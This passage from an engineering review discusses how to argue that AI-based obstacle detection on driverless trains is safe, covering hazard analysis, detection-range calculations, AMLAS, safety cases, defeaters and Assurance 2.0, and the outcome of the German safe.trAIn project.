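**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the engineers look for reasons why each unsafe action might occur. The controller might fail to brake for a person because:

- the detector has never seen a person lying down;
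- the map still shows the track layout from before last month's construction work, so the danger zone is in the wrong place;
- the on-board computer is overloaded and drops the message from the detector;
- a member of staff in the control centre, tired of false alarms, has told the train to ignore objects at this spot.

The train might also fail to stop even after the controller has told it to brake, because wet leaves make the wheels slide. Only the case of the person lying down comes from a weakness in a neural network, so a team that examined only the networks could fix that case and leave the others unaddressed.

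The early release of the brakes shows how a hazard can arise even when the detector is good. Suppose the detector finds a person in 99% of images and the camera takes ten images a second. A train that slows from 100 km/h at 0.7 m/s² needs about 40 seconds to stop, so the camera takes about 400 images, and the detector misses the person in about four of them. If the controller releases the brakes whenever the detector finds no one in an image, it will release them about four times. The remedy is a rule in the controller, such as keeping the brakes on until the detector has found no one for several seconds. Training the network better would only make these releases less frequent.

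After the fourth step, engineers change the design and repeat the analysis, because a new safeguard brings new commands that can also go wrong.

### How far ahead the train must see

The late brake command leads to a number. To stop before it reaches a person, the train must detect them from at least the distance that it covers while the system reacts and the brakes work:

detection range = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

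As an illustration, take a speed of 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² and a reaction time of two seconds. The train needs about 550 metres to brake and covers about 56 metres before the brakes begin to act, which makes about 606 metres. With the same brakes and reaction time, other speeds give very different ranges:

| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Range needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 50 m | about 66 m |
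| 100 km/h | 56 m | 551 m | about 607 m |
| 160 km/h | 89 m | 1,411 m | about 1,500 m |

If slippery rails reduce the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the range at 100 km/h rises to about 830 metres.

These figures depend on the train's speed, its brakes and the rails, so a team cannot get them from a catalogue of AI weaknesses. The list of concerns for the train includes "inadequate planning of performance requirements", which would remind a team to set a range, but the team would have to analyse the hazard to find out what the range should be.

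The requirement can determine whether a system is usable at all. *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the inspection company TÜV NORD's final report on its part of the safe.trAIn project, states that the system did not yet reach the required detection range of 600 metres. A network could pass every check on labels, robustness and synthetic data and still detect a person too late. The task is much easier at low speed. A system that detects people from 70 metres would meet the requirement in the table at 30 km/h but fall far short of it at 100 km/h. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports on a field trial of one low-speed task, automatic stabling (parking trains that are out of service), with a converted train of the Dutch operator NS.

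Human drivers do not meet the requirement at 100 km/h either. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, collect measurements of how far away drivers notice things on the track. In German field experiments, the median distance was 400 metres for a person in a safety jacket, 240 metres for a person without one, and less than 60 metres for either at night. A driver who sees someone 240 metres ahead and brakes as in the example will still be travelling at about 80 km/h when the train reaches them. Engineers therefore have to decide whether a driverless train must be able to stop for everyone on the track or only do as well as a human driver. That decision depends on which risks the railway rules accept as well as on physics.

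### The railway rules and the 1% target

European railway rules already require engineers to start from hazards. EN 50126, the standard for managing safety on railways, covers a system's whole life from the first concept to scrapping, and places the risk analysis before the detailed design. Engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard, the accidents it could cause and the measures against it. An EU regulation of 2013 then gives them three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable:

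- They can apply a code of practice, meaning established rules that already control the hazard.
- They can compare the new system with a similar one that has proved safe enough in use, known as a reference system.
- They can estimate the risk explicitly and compare it with a limit.

Foreste and Viacava tried all three. The specifications for automatic train protection, which stops a train from exceeding its permitted speed, gave them a code of practice that fully controls overspeeding. But most codes assume a driver is on board. They found no suitable reference system for any hazard, because driverless metros run in such different conditions. They therefore had to estimate the risk for most hazards.

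In their estimates, a technical failure that could kill many people may occur at most once in a billion hours, and one that could kill at least one person but affect only very few may occur at most once in ten million hours. Independent safeguards can relax these limits. In an invented example, a failure could cause a derailment, but a separate system prevents 99 out of 100 of them. The function may then fail once in ten million hours instead of once in a billion.

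The safe.trAIn project chose to use the human driver as its reference system. Foreste and Viacava found no reference system, but their analysis left perception to another team, so it does not rule out this choice. Tagiew and Balaji, who work at a research centre of Germany's Federal Railway Authority, argue that the regulation permits comparison with a driver. A reference system must have similar functions and interfaces and work under similar conditions, but need not be identical. They report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye, but a driver has no counterpart to lidar. When a system's inputs differ from the driver's, the regulation still requires at least the same level of safety, but engineers have to show it through another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit estimate. The train in safe.trAIn uses both cameras and lidar, so comparison with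 a driver may not be enough for its approval.

The project's target is a 1% probability of failure on demand. Zeller traces this figure to further analysis and to ATO-Risk, an earlier German study of acceptable risk in automated trains. The equivalent recall of 99% means little until engineers have defined what counts as an occasion and as a success. In the brake example, a detector could find a person in 99% of images and still cause a dangerous release of the brakes. The project therefore counts hits and misses against the definition of each safety function, and measures recall over test scenarios with known correct answers.

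A target per encounter also leads to a different result from a limit per hour. Suppose a train meets a person on the track once in 10,000 hours of running. If it fails to detect the person in 1% of these encounters, it misses someone once in a million hours. That is ten times as often as Foreste and Viacava's limit for a technical failure that could kill one person, before allowing for any other safeguard. The rate is acceptable under the comparison with a driver, which assumes that society already accepts it from drivers.

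There is little evidence about how often drivers miss obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 reactions from 43 qualified drivers, who sounded the horn in a simulator when they saw an orange or brown cube near the track. The project report and the cleaned data give reaction times and distances but not the number of cubes missed, and the paper gives no figure to compare with the 1%. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving the probability of a miss from the raw data, which the dataset also contains, or from further experiments. Their paper also cites an analysis of accidents in one European region, according to which drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and about 12% in all conditions. These figures are compatible with a 1% failure rate, since a driver can notice an obstacle and still be unable to stop. But a system could then match the driver's recall and still hit most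 of the obstacles it detects, so the hazard-led argument must specify a required detection distance as well as a required recall.

Once engineers have a target for the whole system, they can divide it among the components. If two detectors each miss 10% of people and their misses are statistically independent, both miss the same person in 1% of cases. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (2023) uses redundant channels in this way for driverless freight trains. A detector with a recall of 90% could then be good enough as one of the pair, which no test of that detector alone could establish. The calculation fails if the misses are not independent, for example because fog blinds both detectors at once.

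### Passing a requirement to a neural network

A requirement such as "detect a person at 600 metres" is still too general for the people who train the network. AMLAS, a University of York process for building safety arguments for machine learning components, is one way to make it more specific. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

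The process starts with requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole system. During scoping, engineers decide which of them the learned component has to help meet. At this point the requirement must not depend on any machine learning technique or measure. If another sensor or a human supervisor provides a backup, the component's share of the burden can be smaller. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car, whose requirements become more specific step by step:

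1. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position.
2. The box that the network draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.
3. The network must locate the person to within five pixels and detect people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do so in all the lighting conditions expected in operation and whatever the person's pose.
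4. The data must come from cameras in a position like the one on the car, and must include sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting.

For the train, the same translation turns the distance into a size in pixels. Suppose a camera has 4,000 pixels across a 20-degree field of view. At 600 metres, a person half a metre wide and 1.8 metres tall appears about 10 pixels wide and 34 pixels tall. With a 60-degree wide-angle lens, the same person is about 3 pixels wide and 11 pixels tall. The hazard analysis therefore affects the choice of lens. It also means the data team must collect and label enough images in which people are only about 10 pixels wide. A dataset of people at 50 metres would not meet this need, even if it were large, varied and accurately labelled.

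Hawkins and colleagues also want the safety requirements to reflect the consequences of an error. Reading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 matters less than reading it as 70, although each counts as one mistake in an ordinary accuracy score. Engineers check the requirements by having experts review them, or by simulating a system that meets them and observing whether it behaves safely. If developers discover a new way for the network to fail, the safety engineers have to reconsider the hazards and their risk ratings.

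AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its argument assumes that engineers have derived the right requirements for the component from the system's hazards, and the justification for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system. If the required range should have been 800 metres, a flawless AMLAS argument that the component meets a 600-metre requirement would not show that the train is safe.

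### SACRED and railways that do not exist yet

Hazard analysis can begin before anyone has built the system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) proposes a method called SACRED for this early stage, using a possible driverless light railway in Berlin as its case. Siemens Mobility, the company behind much of the catalogue method, supported this hazard-led work.

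SACRED has seven steps. Engineers turn the idea into a model of the place where the train will run and the situations it will meet. They identify hazards and check them against railway experience, for example by interviewing drivers or reading incident reports. If drivers mention a danger the engineers overlooked, the engineers add it to the model and search for hazards again. They then rank the hazards by importance, plan responses to the serious ones, and compare the proposed design with available technology. The last step produces a "safe operating concept", which sets out the conditions and limits within which the train can run safely.

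For railways, the method adds the drivers' knowledge and a distinction between "physical" hazards, which concern effects in the real world, and "digital" hazards, which concern how the computer represents that world. A child on the track would be a physical hazard, and a child whom the software has recorded as a signal post would be a digital one. Hunter and colleagues leave the details of the distinction to later work. They describe a hypothetical system and report no trial, so SACRED is still a proposal, with no evidence yet that it finds more hazards than other methods.

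Advocates of starting from the whole system's hazards mainly argue that a network can perform well on average but fail consistently in a rare class of situations. Suppose that one in 200 people on the track is lying down and that the detector finds everyone except them. Its recall is 99.5%, comfortably above the train project's target, but the train would never stop for someone who had collapsed on the rails. Engineers who analyse the possible situations may set a separate requirement for people lying down, which the overall figure would not prompt them to do.

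### Hazard analysis for general-purpose AI

The hazards of a large language model are harder to list than those of a train, because a train has a known purpose and place of work, while a model may help with programming, medical questions or holiday plans. Mylius nevertheless proposes using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. According to Mylius, the safety frameworks that developers of these models publish mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method of finding hazards. He would apply STPA to the arrangement around a model, including input filters, monitoring, human reviewers and emergency procedures, because these parts can interact dangerously even if each works well alone. He presents STPA as a supplement to tests of a model's abilities and a way to check their coverage.

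His main evidence for its practical value comes from Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months to apply STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google made this judgement itself, in hindsight, and the incidents were service failures rather than injuries.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to help apply the method to a simple application that recommends hiking trails. They started from 20 groups of people the application could affect and arrived at 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One of these was that the application might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. A first list of hazards can therefore be cheap to produce,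 but even a long one may be incomplete.

Habli and colleagues, also at York, fit hazard analysis into a larger structure, the BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded"). The top level is an ethical argument that the benefits and risks are fairly distributed. The level below is a safety argument for the whole system, which deals with each hazardous situation. Arguments about individual AI models support this safety argument, and those for models with a specific purpose follow the AMLAS pattern.

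In the example of a satellite that looks for wildfires, each performance requirement comes from a hazard on the ground. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The service must therefore identify 95% of active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest, locate each to within 200 metres and report it within three hours of the fire starting. Another hazard is that firefighters go to a fire that does not exist and are unavailable for a real one. The service may therefore raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month.

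Habli and colleagues defend the hazard-led argument, but they accept something close to a catalogue of known concerns for some abilities of general-purpose models. They consider abilities such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight a concern in every setting. They say developers should make sure that a model does not show such behaviour even before anyone knows where it will be used, and then assess the safety risk once the setting is known.

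### The objection that hazard analysis says little about AI

Zeller and Schnitzer object that AMLAS stays generic about the weaknesses of AI, and the same objection applies to hazard analysis as a whole. The constraint "the train must stop before it reaches a person" applies equally to a neural network and a human driver, so an analyst can't learn from it that labels can be wrong or that simulated images differ from real ones. Zeller and Schnitzer also found the safety argument for one pedestrian detector very large. That detector comes from *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a study of a car's emergency brake, which reports 34 evidence documents in the AMLAS process.

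The objection is partly right, because in the last step of STPA, engineers have to explain why a detector might miss a person, and they can only write down causes that they know or can discover. A railway engineer who has never trained a network may write "detector fails" and go no further. Hawkins and colleagues offer some help, with advice on labelling, lighting, balance and sensor failure. They cite a medical system that learned to predict kidney failure from data in which 93.6% of the patients were men. But their advice consists of examples, and a team could follow the six stages without encountering every weakness in the Siemens list.

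A defender of the hazard-led argument can accept this and use the catalogue as a source of causes. The order of work still matters, because the hazard determines which weaknesses are important and how far engineers must reduce them. A team can also use a required range and a maximum rate of misses to set the thresholds in the Siemens method. For example, engineers could shift the labels by different amounts and find the shift at which the whole system no longer detects people at 600 metres.

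The train project combined the two approaches. Its overall target came from the comparison with a driver, and Zeller places the catalogue in only one of the five "pillars" of its safety case, the one for development processes. The others are redundancy in the design, an understanding of why the system gives its answers, testing, and monitoring in operation. TÜV NORD judged the procedure suitable in principle but wanted the project to carry it out more completely and thoroughly in many places. Above all, it found too little proof that the measures had the effect the project claimed.

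## The case for hunting for reasons to doubt

Both arguments assume that their list of concerns or hazards is complete, which no engineer can prove. Some safety engineers accept this and use the lists as sources of specific reasons to doubt that a train is safe, rather than as proof that it is. They think engineers should collect such reasons from every source they can find, try to remove them, and become more confident only as they succeed. They use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

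### The dispute over confirmation bias

This view is partly a response to Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA. Leveson argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people whose goal is to show that a system is safe focus on evidence that it is safe and interpret what they find to fit, which is confirmation bias. For example, an engineer who has to show that the track detector copes with fog might test it on a few misty mornings, get good results and stop, while one who has to make it fail would choose the worst stretch of line and wait for the thickest fog.

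Leveson would stop using arguments for safety as the basis for certification. STPA, by contrast, is a search for scenarios in which the system becomes dangerous. She cites an analysis of a missile defence system, in which the analysts looked for ways it could launch a missile inadvertently. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months, and in many of the scenarios every component worked as intended. Leveson says that fault trees and other standard techniques could not have found these problems. This example supports STPA over other hazard analyses, but it is weaker evidence against safety cases, since a safety case can include the results of STPA.

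Leveson also points to the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. She says the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, reads the same investigation differently. Charles Haddon-Cave, who wrote the investigation's report, concluded that a safety case prepared "with proper skill, care and attention" would have prevented the loss. The Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave therefore blamed a bad safety case rather than safety cases in general, but he also warned against assuming safety instead of managing risk, which is close to Leveson's complaint.

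Other defenders of safety cases concede part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases* (2021), reject the objection that engineers only write them once the system is finished, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They also admit there is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. The same is true of most safety activities, because their effects are very hard to measure, so the three would ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and where. One hypothesis they propose testing is that a more rigorous argument does little for an aircraft's conventional brake software but reduces dangerous events in an aircraft that taxis by itself. If that is right, a more rigorous argument is worth the effort for a driverless regional train.

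The computer scientist Peter Ladkin doubted that the criticism applies. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, he asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. In another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he argued that "confirmation bias" originally meant something narrower, in which people act on a belief, experience the world as if it were true, and so come to believe it more strongly. That definition does not settle whether engineers overlook evidence against their own designs. Another participant, who had worked on a three-year railway project with a safety case, agreed with Leveson about the bias but thought it was prevalent under every kind of regulation, in which case abolishing safety cases would not remove it.

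Railway companies cannot stop using safety cases, because the standard EN 50129 requires them. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Engineers can still try to limit the bias.

Hawkins proposes that engineers look for reasons to doubt a safety argument while they write it. After setting out each level of the argument, they list what could be wrong with it before starting the next. His example is an insulin pump whose hazard log contains three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The engineers ask whether the log is complete, and experience with earlier pumps shows that it is not, since some patients are allergic to the materials. They add allergic reactions to the log, extend the argument to cover them, and set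 up a way for users to report new hazards. They also ask whether users might modify the pump, and answer with tests showing that it is tamper-proof. The example is simple, and Hawkins leaves trials on real systems to later work. Because the engineers are criticising their own argument, he also adds a review by people who did not write it.

### Eliminative argumentation

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, built a theory of confidence on removing doubts. They set it out in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) and, more briefly, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013). The theory rests on an idea that goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon, that a claim is justified only to the extent that people have eliminated the reasons for doubting it. A successful test therefore increases confidence only if it removes a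 particular doubt.

Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater, using the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird".

- A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to the claim. Tweety is a penguin.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to think the evidence is wrong. Tweety is really a bat.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason why the conclusion might not follow even though the evidence is right. Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is still too young.

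Hazards and safety concerns both fit into this scheme. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives the presence of a hazard as an example of a rebutting defeater, because it contradicts the claim that the system is safe. Many AI concerns, such as wrong labels in the test data, undermine evidence. The premise that the list is complete is open to an undercutting defeater. In one example, engineers reason that a medical device's keypad will not cause wrong entries if they have dealt with every design error they identified. This reasoning fails if they missed one. The same doubt applies to a catalogue of AI concerns and to a hazard log, and engineers who use this method have to write it down and answer it.

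Goodenough and colleagues express confidence in a claim by counting how many of the doubts they identified have been eliminated. For the claim that the keypad's markings are unambiguous, they identify six doubts and treat four as eliminated, which they write as 4|6 and read as "four out of six". Two doubts remain because the people who tried the keypad were not typical users and did not use it under typical conditions. The count is neither a fraction nor a probability, and engineers can easily inflate it. If they split one of the eliminated doubts into five smaller ones, the count becomes 8|10, although the same two doubts remain. Goodenough and colleagues consider the total less interesting than the list of remaining doubts.

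### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on the safety of critical software for decades, introduced an approach that keeps the ordinary argument in favour of safety but has engineers attack it systematically. Each step should be deductive where possible, so that the conclusion must be true if its supporting statements are. They also want the finished case to be "indefeasible", a term from the theory of knowledge. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they explain that this means no credible new information would change the judgement.

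Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, describe what happens next. Until someone has investigated the doubt, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to "the train is safe". The investigation has three possible results:

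- The engineers refute the doubt. The claim stands, and they can keep the exchange on file for later readers who have the same worry.
- They confirm the doubt and change the argument, the system or both.
- They confirm the doubt but judge it insignificant and accept it openly as a residual risk.

A confirmed doubt normally makes a claim unsupported rather than false. If the detector is poor in fog, the train may still be safe, because lidar or a lower speed may protect people. Concluding that the train is unsafe would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "if not A then not B" from "if A then B".

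In eliminative argumentation, engineers build the argument by raising doubts and removing them, while in Assurance 2.0 they use doubts to test an argument that must be sound without them. The two approaches have a similar rule for when a case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable general-purpose models, states that a case is incomplete until engineers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

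### Three doubts about fog

The claim "the track detector is robust to fog" can illustrate all three types. In the invented scores used earlier, the retrained detector scored 0.83 on images of bad weather, just above the minimum of 0.82. Suppose these images all show fog, which engineers added to pictures taken in clear weather. The engineers then reason that a detector is robust to fog if it reaches the minimum score on foggy images.

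The catalogue for the train includes problems with synthetic data, which suggests an undermining defeater, namely that the artificial fog may not resemble real fog. A simple program adds the same amount of grey haze to the whole picture, whereas real fog hides distant things more than near ones. At a meteorological visibility of 600 metres, rails 100 metres ahead keep about 60% of their contrast and those 600 metres ahead only about 5%. With uniform haze, the far end of the track could be much too easy to see.

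Bloomfield and Rushby use a measure from the statistician I. J. Good to judge how much a piece of evidence (E) supports a claim (C):

support = log [P(E if C is true) ÷ P(E if C is false)]

Suppose a robust detector would pass the test 95% of the time. If the artificial fog is so easy that a non-robust detector would still pass 60% of the time, the ratio of the two pass rates is about 1.6 and its logarithm (to base 10) is 0.2. If the images are realistic and a non-robust detector would pass only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5 and its logarithm is almost 1, so a pass is much stronger evidence of robustness. Engineers can remove the doubt about whether the fog is realistic by calculating it from the distance of each pixel and checking the result against recordings made in real fog.

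The hazard analysis leads to an undercutting defeater. At 100 km/h, the train has to detect a person about 600 metres away, and it must know where the track runs at that distance. Suppose the images are now realistic and the score of 0.83 is correct. The score counts pixels, and distant track covers very few of them. On a straight, level line,

share of track pixels beyond distance D = (d ÷ D)²

where d is the distance to the nearest piece of track in the picture. If d is 10 metres, all the track beyond 100 metres makes up only 1% of the track's pixels. A detector could lose all of it and its score would fall by no more than about 0.01. The evidence is sound, but it does not show that the detector can trace the track in fog as far as the train needs. The Bosch catalogues also contain this doubt in a general form, as the concern that performance measures take too little account of safety.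 But engineers need the braking distance to see that the missing 1% is the part that matters. They can test for the problem by scoring the detector separately at each distance.

To find a rebutting defeater, engineers can go back to the brake command and ask how fog could stop the train from braking for a person. On a line with two tracks, a patch of fog might hide the train's own rails but not the neighbouring ones. The detector then marks the wrong track, the danger zone moves with it, and the person ahead of the train is outside the zone. One recording of this error would refute the claim, however good the average score. If the engineers record in real fog on such lines and never see the error, they have reason to think it is rare, but they still have to decide when they have looked enough.

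Suppose the engineers remove the doubt about artificial fog and, after many recordings, the one about the neighbouring track, but the separate scores show that the detector loses the rails at 200 metres. Goodenough and colleagues would write 2|3. In Assurance 2.0, the claim would be unsupported, and so would any claim that relies on it. The engineers could improve the detector, or they could have the train slow to 30 km/h in fog, so that it needs to see only about 66 metres ahead. The second solution raises a new doubt, because the train now has to recognise fog in time to slow down. That doubt belongs in the hazard analysis, since the detector could work perfectly while the train fails to slow down.

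### Mixed approaches in practice

Engineers on the German train project combined several kinds of argument without adopting this theory as a whole. Because the catalogue of AI concerns belonged to only one of the five pillars of their safety case, they could answer a doubt in one pillar with evidence from another. For example, a second type of sensor, which comes under the redundancy pillar, might help in thick fog, where a camera cannot see however good the labelling is.

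The pillars can also share a weakness. If the test images come from the same few recordings as the training images, a gap in those recordings affects both development and testing. A reviewer therefore has to look for doubts that apply to several pillars at once. TÜV NORD's main criticism of the project was that there was too little proof that the measures had the claimed effect. In these terms, that criticism is an undercutting defeater. Even if the engineers carried out a measure exactly as they said, it may not have reduced the risk.

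UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for driverless road vehicles, combines the approaches more explicitly. Its third edition, from 2023, requires developers to identify hazards, evaluate the risks, and write a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. Developers also work through long lists of prompts covering things engineers tend to forget and mistakes they tend to make. Some prompts are mandatory, others can be left out with a written justification, and some are only suggestions. The lists help developers find what they have not thought about, but a completed list does not replace the argument. Independent assessors then check the safety case. Once the vehicles are on the road, developers track measurements that would show that a claim in the safety case no longer holds.

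### Knowing when to stop

The set of doubts can be incomplete too. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby compare looking for defeaters in an argument with looking for hazards in a system, and leave systematic search methods to a separate document. Without such a method, engineers rely on their own imagination and experience, so they can overlook doubts in the same way they overlook hazards and AI concerns.

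Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, tried to make the search more systematic. They collected defeaters from six safety arguments in ten papers, including their own work on small drones, and sorted them into seven categories:

- faulty logic
- changes or faults in operation
- invalid evidence
- poor requirements
- weaknesses in the design
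- deliberate attacks
- uncertainty

The category for invalid evidence includes gaps in training data, data drift and inadequate metrics, all of which also appear in catalogues of AI concerns. Gohar and colleagues have in effect produced another catalogue, and it has the same problem with completeness. One of its entries is "unknown unknowns", which engineers can use as a reminder that these exist but not to find out what they are. Gohar and colleagues also warn that analysts who keep to fixed categories may become less creative at finding new kinds of doubt. Their sample is small and they leave user testing to later work, so nobody yet knows how many more problems an engineer would find with the list than without it.

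The search for doubts also has no natural end. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise another doubt, and would stop when no further doubt is credible. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise rule out only credible new information. Hawkins tells developers to concentrate on significant challenges and to be "reasonable and proportionate". These limits are sensible, since a team that investigated every conceivable doubt would never finish, but someone has to decide which doubts are credible. A team that is late and over budget may dismiss the remaining doubts as far-fetched, which would reintroduce the confirmation bias that the method was supposed to limit.

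Competent engineers can also have good reasons to disagree about whether a doubt is credible. The Siemens and Bosch teams judged adversarial attacks differently, and no test of a network could have shown which attacks to expect. If a team records a doubt and its reason for dismissing it, a reviewer can at least challenge that reasoning.

Removing doubts does not show how often the train will fail, either. Goodenough and colleagues stress that their count of removed doubts has little or nothing to do with the probability that a claim is true. Engineers have to put the failure rate in the claim itself, for example "the system misses at most 1% of people on the track", and then look for reasons to doubt it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want a safety case to support separate judgements of how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. Engineers still need a hazard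 analysis or a comparison with human drivers to choose the 1% figure.

Outside reviewers are the usual choice to judge a safety argument. They may know about failures elsewhere that are unknown to the developers, and they have less reason to want the argument to succeed. But they can be biased too. In the mailing-list thread, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people who present the evidence, when the regulator should be acting as their adversary. A reviewer who only reads a polished argument about fog will tend to check whether its steps fit together. Reviewers are better able to find a doubt the developers missed if they also get the recordings, the list of dismissed doubts and time to try to make the detector fail.

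## Whether a concern can be shown to be absent

A concern-led argument depends heavily on its fourth premise, that evidence shows each concern in the catalogue is absent or sufficiently mitigated. The German train project tried to supply this evidence for its own list of concerns, and two inspection companies then assessed an example safety case. Their reports show how far the method succeeded in practice. Logic and statistics determine how much a team may conclude when it looks for a weakness and finds none.

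### The outcome for the train's 22 concerns

Zeller and Schnitzer report an outcome for every concern on the project's list. For 17 of them, they name measurements, reviews or documents that can mitigate the concern. They set one aside, concept drift, as not relevant to the train. For the other four, the project could not demonstrate mitigation:

- **Problems with synthetic data.** Methods for measuring the gap between real and artificial images exist, and the project had a theoretical argument for dealing with it. But Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates the absence of this concern, and the project did not manage it either.
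- **Unreliability in corner cases.** Corner cases are rare or extreme situations, such as a person in white clothing in front of snow. Engineers would need a method for finding the corner cases in the operational design domain before they could test the network on them. They would also need a monitor that reliably recognises scenes unlike anything in the training data while the train is running.
- **Uncertainty.** A network may be unsure because an image is ambiguous, because it has seen too few similar images, or because the scene lies outside the domain. The team would have to show that it had dealt with each kind of uncertainty and had a reliable monitor. Zeller and Schnitzer state that the project did not address this topic.
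- **Data drift.** The train's surroundings change after the network has been trained. A monitor would have to detect, in real time, significant changes in the images or a significant drop in performance. Such methods exist, but according to Zeller and Schnitzer the project had not yet applied them to the train.

Other accounts of the project differ on the last two. In his conference talk, Zeller describes the handling of uncertainty as "partially implemented", for example in the fusion stage. The project may have built some of the necessary functions without showing that they were good enough.

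Weiß, Drabek and colleagues at Fraunhofer address data drift with a method called PROWL, which they tried on images from the project's test site. Engineers give it five to ten example images of each kind of object that belongs to the operational design domain. A general-purpose vision model turns these into reference patterns, and PROWL flags anything that resembles none of them. It flagged a car and a shopping trolley on the track, as well as a small signal that nobody had put on the list. For the test site, they report example pictures but no detection rate. Spotting an unfamiliar object in one image is also easier than noticing a gradual change over months, so PROWL may help with data drift without resolving the concern.

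All four open concerns involve differences between test conditions and conditions in service, so they also affect other concerns on the list. For example, lack of robustness is one of the 17 concerns with a method, but engineers test for it with artificially altered images. Part of the evidence therefore depends on the open question about synthetic data.

Having a method for a concern is also different from having a result. Zeller and Schnitzer give no scores or thresholds for the 17. Weiß and colleagues explain that the metrics had no defined thresholds, so the partners judged only qualitatively how much each metric contributed to the safety case. They and each metric's developers considered whether the metric had already shown that a safety goal was met or could plausibly help to show it. They expect quantitative judgements to be possible once engineers derive thresholds for a real system.

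Without thresholds, the project could not complete the step of the *Landscape* method that turns each measurement into a yes-or-no answer. It also had no established way to decide how many metrics are enough for a property such as explainability. The partners considered checking the metrics against the safety argument, but that required a complete argument. They also considered checking them against the standards, but the standards were too abstract.

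One of Fraunhofer's methods did produce a clear answer. An expert uses a software tool, ScrutinAI, to search a network's test results for weaknesses, for instance by comparing its performance on children and adults. The score is 0 if the expert finds an unacceptable weakness. Otherwise, it is the time spent searching divided by the time such a search should take. An interim version of the project's person detector scored 0 because it found only 849 of the 4,995 people in the test images (17%).

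Many of those people were tiny or far away, so the figure does not mean that the detector would miss five out of six people in front of a train. The analysts assumed that it should find anyone at least 36 pixels tall and could miss anyone shorter than 30. Whether that is safe depends on the camera. In the earlier example, a person 600 metres away was about 34 pixels tall through a narrow lens but only 11 through a wide-angle one. The detector also missed several people in crowded streets, and in some images it found one person but missed another standing next to them.

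### What the assessors and other partners reported

Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the final report of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, states that the project did not fully prove that its measures were effective. The argument was not yet convincing in several places, possibly because time, money and data were limited. Röhrig gives three examples:

- how the project chose its acceptance criteria and thresholds;
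- what the heatmaps prove, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network most, since experts interpret them subjectively;
- whether the tests were large and representative enough.

In initial tests, the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use. Röhrig still considers the method promising and says engineers would only have to apply it more fully and precisely. TÜV NORD reached a similar conclusion, but added that the evidence was less mature than is usual for conventional software and that the project had not examined whether its software tools were suitable. These tools matter more than in ordinary programming because a network gets its behaviour from training, and an error in a training tool is hard to find in the finished network.

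Röhrig also challenges the catalogue's assumption that engineers can control AI's systematic faults during development, as they do in conventional software. According to Röhrig, engineers cannot prevent these faults or find them by analysis in the same way, so they have to use targeted tests, which can never cover every scenario. If that is right, a review of the development process is weaker evidence for a neural network than for a door control, and the safety case depends more on what the tests can detect.

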